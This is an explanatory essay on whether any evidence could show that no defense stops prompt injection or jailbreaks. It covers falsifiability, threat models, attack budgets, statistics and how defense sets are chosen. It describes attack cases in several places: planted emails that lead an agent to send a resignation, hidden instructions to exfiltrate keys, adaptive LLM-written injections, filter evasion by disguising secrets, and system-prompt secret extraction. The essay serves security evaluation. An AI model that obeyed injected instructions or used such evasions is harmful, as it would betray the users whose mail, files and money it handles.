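# What evidence could show that no safety defense works against an attack

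## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Companies now connect them to mailboxes, browsers and files so they can carry out tasks. Attackers write text that makes a model do something its developer or user would not allow. Developers have built many kinds of defense in response, and attackers have got past a good number of them. Some researchers have concluded that no defense will ever be good enough.

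Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan state that view plainly in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They write that vendors can block particular techniques once someone discovers them, but that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs".

For that sentence to be true, every general safeguard that a developer could put on a present-day LLM must be vulnerable to some attack. A long list of broken safeguards does not prove this, since the next one might hold. Schneier and Raghavan are less certain further down the page, where they admit that they do not know whether anyone can build an immune LLM that takes in trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel.

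### An assistant that reads email

An assistant built on an LLM may be able to read and send its user's email. When the user asks for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant passes them to the model, so anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of this danger. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

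That was a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model processes for someone else, so that the model acts against its user's intent. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer has forbidden. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but Schneier and Raghavan count both as prompt injection.

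An *attack class* is a set of attacks that share a route or method, such as all prompt injections. A *defense* is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make an attack fail. For the email assistant, this could mean training it further, filtering its incoming mail, or removing its permission to send anything. A *universal claim* is a claim that every defense in a stated collection, the *defense set*, fails against at least one attack in the class. The attack may differ from one defense to the next.

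Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker has to work with. The *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and wants. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) specifies the threat model for a public competition in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. They tried to make it send a particular message to a particular address. They knew which defenses were in place and how they worked, and they got feedback on each submission. They did not know the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the exact name of its tool for sending email, and they could not see what the model wrote. In other threat models, the attacker has more access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has the model's full internals, one who sees only its outputs and their probabilities, and one who sees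 only the outputs.

The *attack budget* is the number of attempts, or the amount of time, computing power or money, that the attacker may use. It can determine whether a defense appears to work. In the first phase of the competition, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before succeeding against a text classifier, and 506 against a second LLM that judged each email. The spread around both averages was very wide, but a tester who stopped every team at 100 attempts would have rated the LLM judge much higher than a tester who allowed 1,000.

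An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defense it faces, which can make it succeed much more often. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. Ready-made emails got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another LLM write the emails, gave that LLM the assistant's system prompt, and let it revise after each failure, in three independent runs of up to 15 rounds. The success rate rose to 96.7%.

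Those percentages are *attack success rates*, which mean little unless the reader knows what they are a share of. In the first phase of the *LLMail-Inject* competition, fewer than 1% of some 371,000 submissions succeeded from start to finish, but in one of the harder scenarios, with the text classifier as the defense, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got through. The first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded across the whole phase, while the second is the share of attackers who succeeded in one scenario. The second matters more to a user whose mailbox is under attack by a patient adversary. The invented examples below use a third measure, the share of attack goals reached within the budget.

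Success is easy to check in the email case because the assistant either sent the message or did not. For jailbreaks, success usually means that the model produced something harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether an output is harmful is a subjective judgment, often left to another LLM that attackers can also fool.

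A claim that no defense works needs a *utility floor*, the minimum usefulness a system must keep for its defense to count. As Rando and colleagues note, an assistant that refuses every request is perfectly secure but useless. Without a utility floor, refusing every request would count as a defense and refute the claim that no defense works.

The floor also matters in more realistic cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. A defense that stops the assistant from acting on anything in an email will block real approvals as well as forged ones. In the competition, a defense called spotlighting marked the untrusted text, changed its spacing and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. Almost no attack succeeded against it when the model was Phi-3, one of the two in the competition,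 and the list of emails was long. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues suspected that Phi-3 could not process the complicated formatting, and they treated the other model, which stayed useful, as the more realistic test.

### Three statements behind "it doesn't work"

People who say that defenses against an attack "don't work" may mean any of three things:

- Attacks defeated the defenses that somebody tested.
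- The defenses that somebody tested were ineffective.
- No possible defense works.

Here, a defense is *defeated* if attacks against it still succeed at or above a stated rate within a stated budget. It is *ineffective* if it lowers attack success by less than the *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter, which is fixed before anyone sees the data. A defeated defense may still lower attack success by enough to matter.

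A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a tester counts a defense as defeated if the attack achieves at least half of its goals, with up to 500 attempts per goal, and sets the equivalence margin at five percentage points.

| Goals reached without the defense | Goals reached with it | Defeated? | Ineffective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | Yes | No |
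| 95% | 2% | No | No |
| 3% | 2% | No | Yes |

In the second row, the defense is defeated and should not be the only protection for a mailbox full of tax records. But it still stops attackers from reaching 35 of every 100 goals they would otherwise have reached. A developer who removed it because someone called it useless would make the assistant less secure. In the bottom row, the defense passes its test but does little, because the system was already hard to attack.

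In the competition scenario where 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 17% beat a stack of all the defenses. If a defense is defeated when at least one team in ten beats it, both count as defeated, but the stack is clearly not equivalent to the classifier alone.

The step from tested defenses to all possible ones is larger, and easy to take without noticing. Sander Schulhoff, who worked with Nasr and colleagues to break twelve published defenses, goes from those results to stating flatly in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "AI Guardrails don't work". A guardrail is a model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The essay also reports that guardrails did not deter attackers, "even if it took them a bit longer". That delay is an effect, however small, and the remark is about guardrails that somebody had tried.

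Such tests, however many are run, cannot show that every possible defense fails. Showing that requires an argument about defenses nobody has built yet. The strongest form is an impossibility theorem, a proof that no defense meeting stated conditions can reach a stated goal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument of this type for assistants that must act on claims they cannot verify, and they add that it "does not mean defenses are futile".

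Several well-known warnings are also weaker than they sound. OpenAI calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" but in the same passage expects to keep reducing the risk. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance for software, called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026, but a problem that is unresolved now could still be solved later.

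### The statistics needed later

The table gives its percentages as if they were exact. A real test uses only a sample of attack goals, so the observed rates will vary by chance.

If the tester in the second row tried 200 goals on each side, attackers reached 190 without the defense (95%) and 120 with it (60%). The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, usually that there is no difference. Here it is that the defense does nothing. From the data the tester computes a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also relies on every other assumption about how the tester collected and selected the data. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when P is 0.05 or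 less, and in this example it is far below that.

A *confidence interval* is more informative, because it gives a range of sizes for the effect. For these data, the 95% interval is a fall of about 27 to 42 percentage points. Differences outside the range fit the data poorly. The "95%" means that, over many valid uses of the method, about 95% of the intervals it produces will contain the true value. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

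Now suppose that the tester could try only 20 goals on each side, and that attackers reach 19 without the defense and 16 with it. The difference is not significant (P is about 0.34), but that does not show that the defense made no difference. The 95% interval for the change in attackers' success rate now runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 37, so the result is compatible with a defense that has no effect and with one as good as the defense in the larger test.

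The small test lacks *power*, the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. If the defense cut success from 95% to 80%, a test with 20 goals on each side would detect this about 17% of the time, and a test with 200 on each side about 99% of the time. A non-significant result from the small test was therefore likely whether or not the defense had that effect. To show that a defense is ineffective, a tester needs an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than the equivalence margin.

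The mistake is common among trained scientists. Halsey (2025) estimates in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of research papers misreport non-significant results as showing no effect.

The interval accounts for chance only in the attacks that the tester tried, a limit that matters more in security than in most fields. A tester who had only the ready-made emails from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study could have sent thousands of them, obtained a very narrow interval near 1%, and learned nothing about the attacker who succeeds 96.7% of the time. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues hold that experiments cannot prove a defense robust. At most, a tester can try hard to break the defense and fail.

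### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who accepts a false claim that no defense works gives up on a problem that has a solution. People could have made this mistake about SQL injection, an attack in which a person types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, researchers described the attack in the 1990s and it peaked around 2010, after exposing a great deal of data. While the attack was common, an observer could have listed many compromised websites. Yet the problem had a fix, the parameterised query, which keeps the database from ever treating a user's input as a command, and such attacks are now rare on websites. David C doubts that prompt injection will get a similar fix, because an LLM has no built-in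 distinction between instructions and data.

Schulhoff's essay contains a smaller and more recent example. In it, Schulhoff recommended CaMeL, a defense that limits what an assistant may do during a task, but said it fails when the task requires both reading and sending email. In February 2026 Schulhoff added a correction saying that the essay had misdescribed CaMeL and that the attack does not work against it. Anyone who had ruled out CaMeL for such tasks because of the first version had relied on an error.

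The opposite error is to reject a universal claim that is true and so rely on a defense that fails. David C warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and fears that if developers build LLMs into most applications without planning for the attack, a wave of breaches will follow like the one SQL injection caused. This error harms users, whose assistant forwards the tax records while its owner believes the filter is working. Researchers also lose years to repairs that cannot succeed. Rando and colleagues caution that another decade of work on such attacks may bring no meaningful progress, although their main complaint is that the problems have become hard to define and measure.

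How much evidence to demand depends on whether it would be worse to trust a defense that fails or to give up on one that works. If an assistant can only write summaries for its owner to read, a defense that sometimes fails may be tolerable, and giving up on defenses would be a waste. If the assistant can move money, whoever claims the defense works should carry the burden of proof.

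## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

Anyone who says that no defense works should be able to describe a test result that would change their mind. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) argues that many statements about security are *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be wrong. Herley took most of his examples from passwords, but his argument applies almost unchanged to language models.

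### Why no test can refute the bare claim

The argument starts from the fact that insecurity is easier to observe than security. When a thief empties an online bank account, its protection has clearly failed. When nothing happens, the account may be secure, or nobody may have attacked it in the right way yet. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not show that the password is secure, because calling it secure is partly a claim about the future.

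*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes a flaw that researchers found only after five years. In 2018, Google released an image-cropping tool for Android phones that marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped but left its data in the file. Anyone who sent a cropped photograph of a credit card might therefore have sent the cropped part too.

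Suppose an expert says that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure. To refute this, someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, but nobody can observe that any password is secure. For the same reason, no observation can refute a claim that all things of a certain kind are insecure. Herley's proof of this is short and doesn't depend on anything specific to passwords.

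Defining security as something a tester can measure, such as withstanding 100 trillion guesses, does not help. Herley and van Oorschot point out in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a secure password must then withstand 100 trillion guesses by definition. This does not tell us whether thieves will get into the account. Saying that something bad *can* happen, instead of that it will, does not help either, because this is true of anything that nobody has made impossible.

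To refute the claim that every defense against prompt injection fails, someone would have to show that a defense works, meaning that no attack will beat it. No finite test can show that. If a tester makes 10,000 attempts and none gets through, a supporter of the claim can answer that the next one might, or that a cleverer tester would have succeeded, and can give the same answer after any test. The claim may still be true, but surviving tests that it could not have failed is not evidence for it.

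In Herley's examples, the imbalance leads people to add defenses and never drop any. Someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. The universal claim instead leads people to drop defenses that may work, and again no result can show them that they have made a mistake.

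### Herley's partial remedy

The remedy grew out of a milder sort of claim, that some measure improves security. Suppose researchers find that people who use the measure suffer as much harm as people who don't. Supporters could reply that the measure helps only in circumstances that didn't arise during the study, as lifeboats help only if the ship sinks. They could also say that attackers have an easier route for the moment, or that the attack is too rare for the study to have detected a difference. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Any of these replies may be correct, but if supporters can always fall back on one of them, no result counts against the measure.

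Herley therefore asks supporters to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The claim then takes this form:

Outcome(with the measure | conditions) > Outcome(without it | conditions)

The vertical bar means "given that", and a greater outcome is a better one. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. If passengers with lifeboats drown as often as passengers without them when ships sink, the claim is wrong.

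Herley calls this only a partial answer, because for some claims nobody can find suitable conditions, and if the conditions are vague, there is again no evidence that could count against the claim. If the condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", for example, someone can always say that a failed attacker was not motivated enough. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advised managers to try to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

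### Five blanks to fill in

The universal claim predicts that attackers will get through, so its supporters have to state the conditions under which an attacker's failure would count against it. They can do this by filling in the five italicized parts of a sentence:

> For every defense in *the defense set* that keeps the system above *the utility floor*, an attacker with *the stated knowledge, access and budget* will find attacks in *the attack class* that succeed at *the stated rate* or higher.

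The claim is worded with "will find" so that a failed search can count against it. It is wrong if an attacker of the specified kind uses the whole budget and finds no successful attack. No failed search could disprove a claim that such attacks exist.

If a claim doesn't state the class of attack, people can switch to a different kind of attack whenever a defense holds. In the interview, Herley remarks that a 20-character password is no use if a criminal has a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, on the user's machine. That is true, but it isn't evidence that criminals can guess such passwords. Likewise, stealing someone's laptop to read their mail doesn't show that prompt injection can get past the mail filter.

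Changing the threat model can reverse the conclusion about whether a defense works. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested defenses that alter a model's outputs to stop a competitor from training a copy on them. The conclusion about a defense depended on the assumed attacker and, even under a single threat model, on how fully the attacker used the powers allowed. A tester who uses only some of those powers has therefore not tested the claim.

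The claim cannot be refuted if it allows attackers unlimited attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack may fail many times and then succeed. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in 100,000 chance of success. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes a million has a 99.995% chance. With no limit, attackers would eventually beat any defense that left them a constant chance per attempt, however small, so we would learn very little from the claim about how good the defenses are. Every real test also has to end, so supporters could dismiss any test in which the attack failed by saying that it ended too soon.

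If the claim that no defense works doesn't specify which defenses it covers, its supporters can say that any defense that holds doesn't count. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate this with the saying that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Nobody can refute it, because anyone who does take sugar is said not to be a *true* Scotsman. Schneier and Raghavan's statement that "general safeguards" are impossible has a similar problem, because if a safeguard worked for email assistants, someone could say that it was not general. Supporters can avoid this by listing the defenses by name or giving a rule for which ones count, as long as they do so before they see the results.

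Without a utility floor, a minimum level of usefulness that any defense must preserve, anyone could refute the claim by switching the assistant off. The first reader to comment on *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) suggested something similar half in jest, replying "Don't use LLMs" to the article's statement that nobody knew how to defend against prompt injection.

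A floor can also be too high. If it requires the assistant to act on every genuine request without checking anything, some forged requests are bound to succeed whatever the defense. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the assistant could sometimes ask its user, or check a cryptographic signature that proves who sent the message. The floor should specify whether the assistant may make these checks and how often.

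The claim must also specify what success rate counts as defeat. Schulhoff writes that all models of the type behind today's chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks, meaning that "none are perfectly adversarially robust". By that standard, a defense fails whether it lets through half of all attacks or one in a billion. The rate and the budget also depend on each other. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, the attacking LLM succeeded with its first email in 61.4% of cases, and with the full series of up to 45 emails in 96.7%. If defeat means success in at least 80% of cases, an attacker who can send 45 emails defeats the assistant, but one who can send only a single email does not.

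### Who chooses first

Even with every blank filled, a claim can be ambiguous about whether one attack beats every defense or each defense has its own attack that beats it. The title of Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) can be read either way. The article reports on a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency. The main theorem in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) covers checkers, meaning guardrails of any kind, and has the form "for any checker there exists" something that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev concludes that every policy has prompts that evade it, and those prompts may differ from one policy to the next.

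The possibilities are easier to tell apart in an invented example where three attacks are tried against three defenses of an email assistant: a text classifier, a second LLM that judges each email, and extra training for the assistant's own model.

| | Text classifier | LLM judge | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Attack B | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
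| Attack C | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Every column contains a success, so for every defense there is an attack that beats it. No row consists entirely of successes, so no single attack beats every defense. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the claim that every defense has an attack that beats it begins ∀ defense ∃ attack. The claim that a single attack beats every defense, which is false here, begins ∃ attack ∀ defense. The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa.

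The table also shows that each attack has a defense that stops it, because the judge stops A, the classifier stops B, and the extra training stops C. The developer can therefore always stop the attack if the attacker must commit first and the developer may then choose a defense. But if the developer must choose first and leave the defense in place, an attacker who knows the choice can always pick an attack that works. Changing one cell, so that C also beat the extra training, would end the developer's advantage from choosing second, because none of the three defenses would stop C.

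The claim that attack C beats every defense is stronger than the claim that every defense has *some* attack that beats it, and it is much easier to refute. A single defense that stops C refutes the stronger claim. It doesn't refute the weaker one, because A, B or an attack that nobody has written yet might still beat that defense. Most statements that "nothing works" against jailbreaks or prompt injection make the weaker claim, which is more likely to be true but takes far more work to test.

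Some attacks carry over from one system to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails they had developed against Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases against OpenAI's gpt-5.4, 89.3% against its gpt-5.2 and 92.6% against Google's gemini-3-pro. This is some evidence that attackers do not always have to start afresh. But the result is for a collection of emails rather than a single one, and the researchers compared models, not defenses that a developer had added to a model.

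In real deployments, attackers and defenders both keep adapting. Vassilev notes that prompts that beat an old policy may fail against an updated one, and that the proof provides no method for finding new prompts. The agency's announcement accordingly recommends constantly searching for new attacks and updating defenses in response, until finding another attack takes more resources than attackers have. Böhme proposes much the same cycle for software in general and compares defenses to fishing nets. Some fish will slip through any net, but the net is still useful, and its owner can mend it after seeing which fish escaped.

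A claim about fixed defenses does not establish what happens when developers can respond. Supporters of the claim should say whether the developer may change the defense during the test, how soon after an attack, and whether the attacker may then try again. The delay matters to users because an update that arrives a week after an attacker has copied their mailbox stops the next theft, but the attacker still has the copied mail.

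### Unequal standards of proof

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that researchers usually hold defenses to a higher standard than attacks. They accept an attack if it works against a single version of one model, in circumstances that suit the attacker. They expect a defense to withstand adaptive attackers on many models and datasets, while keeping the system efficient and useful. Zhang describes defensive claims as "implicitly universal", whereas attack claims "need only be existential". One example is attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants share while training a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single item of data, but a defense is expected to work under broader and more realistic conditions.

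Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Among those from security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defenses. These counts are weak evidence about standards of proof, and they partly reflect which papers the reviewers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges. Researchers may also need to do more work on attacks while they are still learning how systems fail, although Zhang doubts that this explains the imbalance in areas studied for years. The point about standards doesn't depend on the counts, because one successful attack refutes the claim that a defense stops everything, while no number of failed attacks can prove it.

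A single defense that holds would refute the claim that every defense fails. Supporters of the claim therefore carry the burden of proof that usually falls on defenders. They have to show that attacks succeed against one defense after another, on current models, within the same budget and with the system still useful. A bank still doesn't have to trust a filter just because nobody has broken it yet.

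Many papers reporting successful attacks may still not establish that no defense works. Suppose one paper breaks a filter with full access to the model's internals, another breaks a model that its developer has since replaced, and a third breaks a monitor after an unlimited number of attempts. All three can be correct, yet nobody can combine them into a single claim, because each tests a different defense under different conditions. Herley and van Oorschot make a related complaint that papers on attacks too often fail to say which hypothesis the attack tests. Researchers learn less from breaking a system that everyone already believed insecure than from breaking one that they trusted.

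### Rewriting a published sentence

In a post from August 2025, Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," and many people in the field would have agreed. An agentic system can take actions, such as searching files or sending email. The post supports this claim about all such systems by describing one attack on one product. In the demonstration, hidden instructions in a document were meant to make ChatGPT search a user's online files for secret access keys and send them to an outside server.

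The sentence has an advantage over claims that defense is impossible, because it covers only systems that existed at the time. Somebody could, in principle, have listed them. The attack class is fairly clear from the context, but the other blanks are empty. Here is one way to fill them in for email assistants, with numbers chosen for illustration:

> This claim covers every email assistant that was on public sale in August 2025 and that, with the defenses its maker had installed, completes at least 90% of a fixed list of ordinary office tasks. By placing instructions in email or shared documents, a team of three experienced testers will get each assistant to take at least half of 200 actions that were chosen in advance and that the user has not authorized. The testers know which defenses are in place, see only what the assistant does, and have up to 500 attempts per action.

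One assistant could now refute the claim. Suppose it completes 95% of the office tasks, and the testers use their full budget but reach only 30 of the 200 goals. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%, far below the required half. If they reached 95 goals instead, the interval would be about 41% to 54%, which includes half, so the result would not settle the claim. Supporters of the claim might still object that the testers were not good enough, so both sides should agree on the team before testing starts.

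The new version is narrower than the original. It leaves out coding agents and web browsers, and making the same claim about the assistants of late 2026 would require new tests. Schneier may also have used "secure" more strictly, to mean that no attack ever succeeds. In that case, an attack would defeat an assistant by achieving just one of the 200 goals, rather than half. That standard is too strict for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it may be right for one that pays invoices.

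## Choosing which defenses the claim covers

The rewritten claim covers products on sale in a single month. Defenses are harder to list than those products because some exist only in research papers, some companies keep theirs secret, and nobody has tried most combinations. Anyone claiming that all defenses fail can choose the set of defenses in four ways.

| How to build the defense set | What it leaves out | What follows if every defense in it fails |
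|---|---|---|
| List published defenses | Secret and commercial defenses, and papers whose code nobody can run | The defenses published in that place and period failed |
| Pick one or more examples of each mechanism | Better versions of the same idea, and mechanisms the tester overlooked | At least one version of each mechanism failed |
| Invite defenders to submit their best work | Whatever the rules forbid, and people who did not enter | The people who entered did not succeed under those rules |
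| Write a formal definition | Whatever falls outside the definition | Every defense that meets the definition fails, including those nobody has built, provided there is a proof |

### Published lists and hand-picked examples

Using a published list of defenses lets a skeptic repeat the search. For *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for three phrases, left out papers on jailbreaks, and stopped on October 20, 2025. They found 41 papers on defenses.

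A tester may find a paper describing a defense but be unable to run its code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for defenses against *adversarial examples*, here images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large online archive in ten years. Software cut these to 1,652 candidates, and a manual check left 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could run the code from only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, which does not show how well the defenses work. Someone who broke all 46 would still have left 165 suitable papers untested.

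A rule for building the list can also leave out the strongest defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image defenses from a single conference, but left out those that came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the signal that attackers use to improve an image step by step, and the researchers got past all seven, at least in part. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two kinds of image defense that still withstand adaptive attacks. One comes with a guarantee, and the other is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacks. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in 2018 that all image defenses fail, although both kinds have serious drawbacks. Adversarial training makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and the guarantees typically cover only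 the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice.

Testers can cover more ideas with less work by choosing example defenses for each mechanism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose defenses that had been accepted at one of three leading conferences and that clearly illustrated some concept. When two defenses rested on the same idea, they kept one. They beat all thirteen and reported on every defense in their original selection, so readers know they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

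Even so, Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that the techniques were worthless, and they allowed that other versions of some might make a classifier more robust. They also chose the thirteen defenses by hand rather than at random, so the usual statistics do not extend the result to untested defenses.

### The open call at SaTML

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a contest that gave defenders a chance to show that a defense could work. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. Each defense had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its system prompt. The best defenses and the best attacks won cash prizes.

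Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted 72 defenses. The organizers checked whether each chatbot could still answer ordinary test questions, and 44 defenses passed. Attackers then held 137,063 chats with chatbots using those 44 defenses and extracted the secret at least once from each defense.

A defense counted as broken if a single team succeeded once. Only 4% of the chats ended in a correct guess, but if we count each team's work on each defense as one case, the team found the secret in 610 of 1,186 cases, or about half. The organizers also ranked the defenses by how many teams had broken them, which is more informative than saying only that all 44 were broken.

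The rules also limited what defenders could build. They had three tools:

- up to 512 characters of extra instructions in the system prompt;
- a filter written in Python, a programming language, which could change or block the chatbot's replies and could be no longer than 512 characters;
- a second filter, in which an LLM edited the replies according to a prompt of at most 512 characters.

The chatbot itself had to run on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B, both released in 2023 or earlier. Within these limits, all three prizewinning defenses put decoy secrets in the prompt, so that an attacker who extracted a secret could not be sure it was the real one.

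The contest excluded many other defenses. Teams could not retrain the model, inspect its internal workings, or use a newer one, and they could not change a defense once the attacks had begun. The rules banned defenses that stopped answering after a certain number of questions, and teams had no way to suspend an attacker's account. The rules also banned putting the secret out of the chatbot's reach, although a developer with a real password to protect should do that. This ban makes sense in a contest about keeping secrets, but it removes the simplest solution from the set of defenses tested.

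The 28 rejected defenses are also missing. Some might have kept the secret, but nobody attacked them in the contest. Their absence does not affect a claim with a similar utility floor, because it would not cover them.

The contest therefore shows only that, with short prompts and short filters around two models of that time, none of the 44 accepted defenses kept a six-character secret from every attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a secret may not represent other tasks that worry developers.

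Other open calls restrict entries for different reasons. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, excludes some designs that make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. For example, it excludes models that solve a new optimization problem for each image. Its creators considered reliable measurement more important than admitting every defense. They acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the ranking and promised to lift them once reliable tests existed.

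The SaTML rules also amount to a formal definition, and it covers too many defenses to test one by one. An ordinary English keyboard can produce 95 different characters, which allows more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> different system prompts of 512 characters, even before anyone adds a filter. Most of them are gibberish, but no contest could test even all the sensible ones. A claim about all of them therefore needs a proof, like Vassilev's theorem, which covers every checker of a certain kind. The definition still has to match what developers build. For example, a theorem about programs that judge whether text is safe does not apply to a defense that denies an assistant permission to send email.

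### How the categories change the verdict

Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Three add or rearrange text in the prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. If a defense counts as defeated when at least half of attacks succeed, their results can support three different claims.

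| Sentence | Tested defenses behind it | Examples of what it also covers, untested |
|---|---|---|
| "Every prompt defense fails" | 3 | Prompts with other wording |
| "Every defense inside the model fails" | 6 | Detectors that read the model's internal activity |
| "Every defense fails" | 12 | Limits on permissions, human approval, account bans |

The last sentence is supported by the most tests, but it generalizes furthest beyond them. A stricter definition of defeat would also change the verdict. If defeating a defense required attacks to succeed at least 90% of the time, the automated attacks would still have defeated all six defenses inside the model, but not every filter, because they got past the PIGuard filter only 71% of the time.

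A wider category can also include a defense that survived. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, used one LLM to attack a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. All four prompt defenses failed, the last in round 277. A screen for incoming messages that combined fixed patterns with an LLM classifier failed in round 39. The sixth defense, an ordinary program that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, let nothing through in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Every defense that relied on an LLM failed when used alone, but it would be false to say that every defense failed.

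The test could not have found the most obvious weakness of the filter that survived it. The filter blocked replies that contained the secret in its original form, ignoring capitalization, and the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in that same form. A reply that gave the secret in code would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. In the SaTML contest, attackers beat similar filters by getting the chatbot to disguise the secret. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defenses, and the paper recommends those tools.

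Researchers also disagree about which category some defenses belong to. A defense called MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's original request. If the assistant still attempts the same actions, they probably came from an attacker's instructions. Nasr and colleagues classify MELON as a secret-knowledge defense, while Wang and colleagues count it among the defenses that control an assistant's actions. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on another defense, also puts MELON in the action-controlling group, but it includes a text classifier there too, and Wang and colleagues treat classifiers as defenses that work on text. Whether Nasr and colleagues tested any action-controlling defense therefore depends on the scheme. A claim about a category should name the defenses used to represent it, so that readers can classify them differently.

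### Defenses outside the model

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 16 of the 41 defenses control what the assistant does, rather than its text or its training. Sorted the same way, only one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, MELON, is of this kind. So for a large part of the published work, there is little evidence that "every defense fails".

The simplest control is to take away a permission. An assistant that cannot send email will not forward tax records, whatever an attacker writes. Whether this counts as a defense depends on the utility floor, since some users want an assistant that sends email. More elaborate designs restrict only what the assistant can do with untrusted text. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses and found that those that control actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended assistant, or refused so early that the assistant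 could not do complex tasks.

Human approval is another control. Wang and colleagues note that it can guarantee security if the people involved never make mistakes, but that it slows everything down. A fair test has to include those people. If an attack persuades the assistant to propose a payment and the user declines it, a tester who looks only at the assistant will record a success for the attacker, although no money moved. A tester who assumes that users always notice will miss the harmful payments that users approve.

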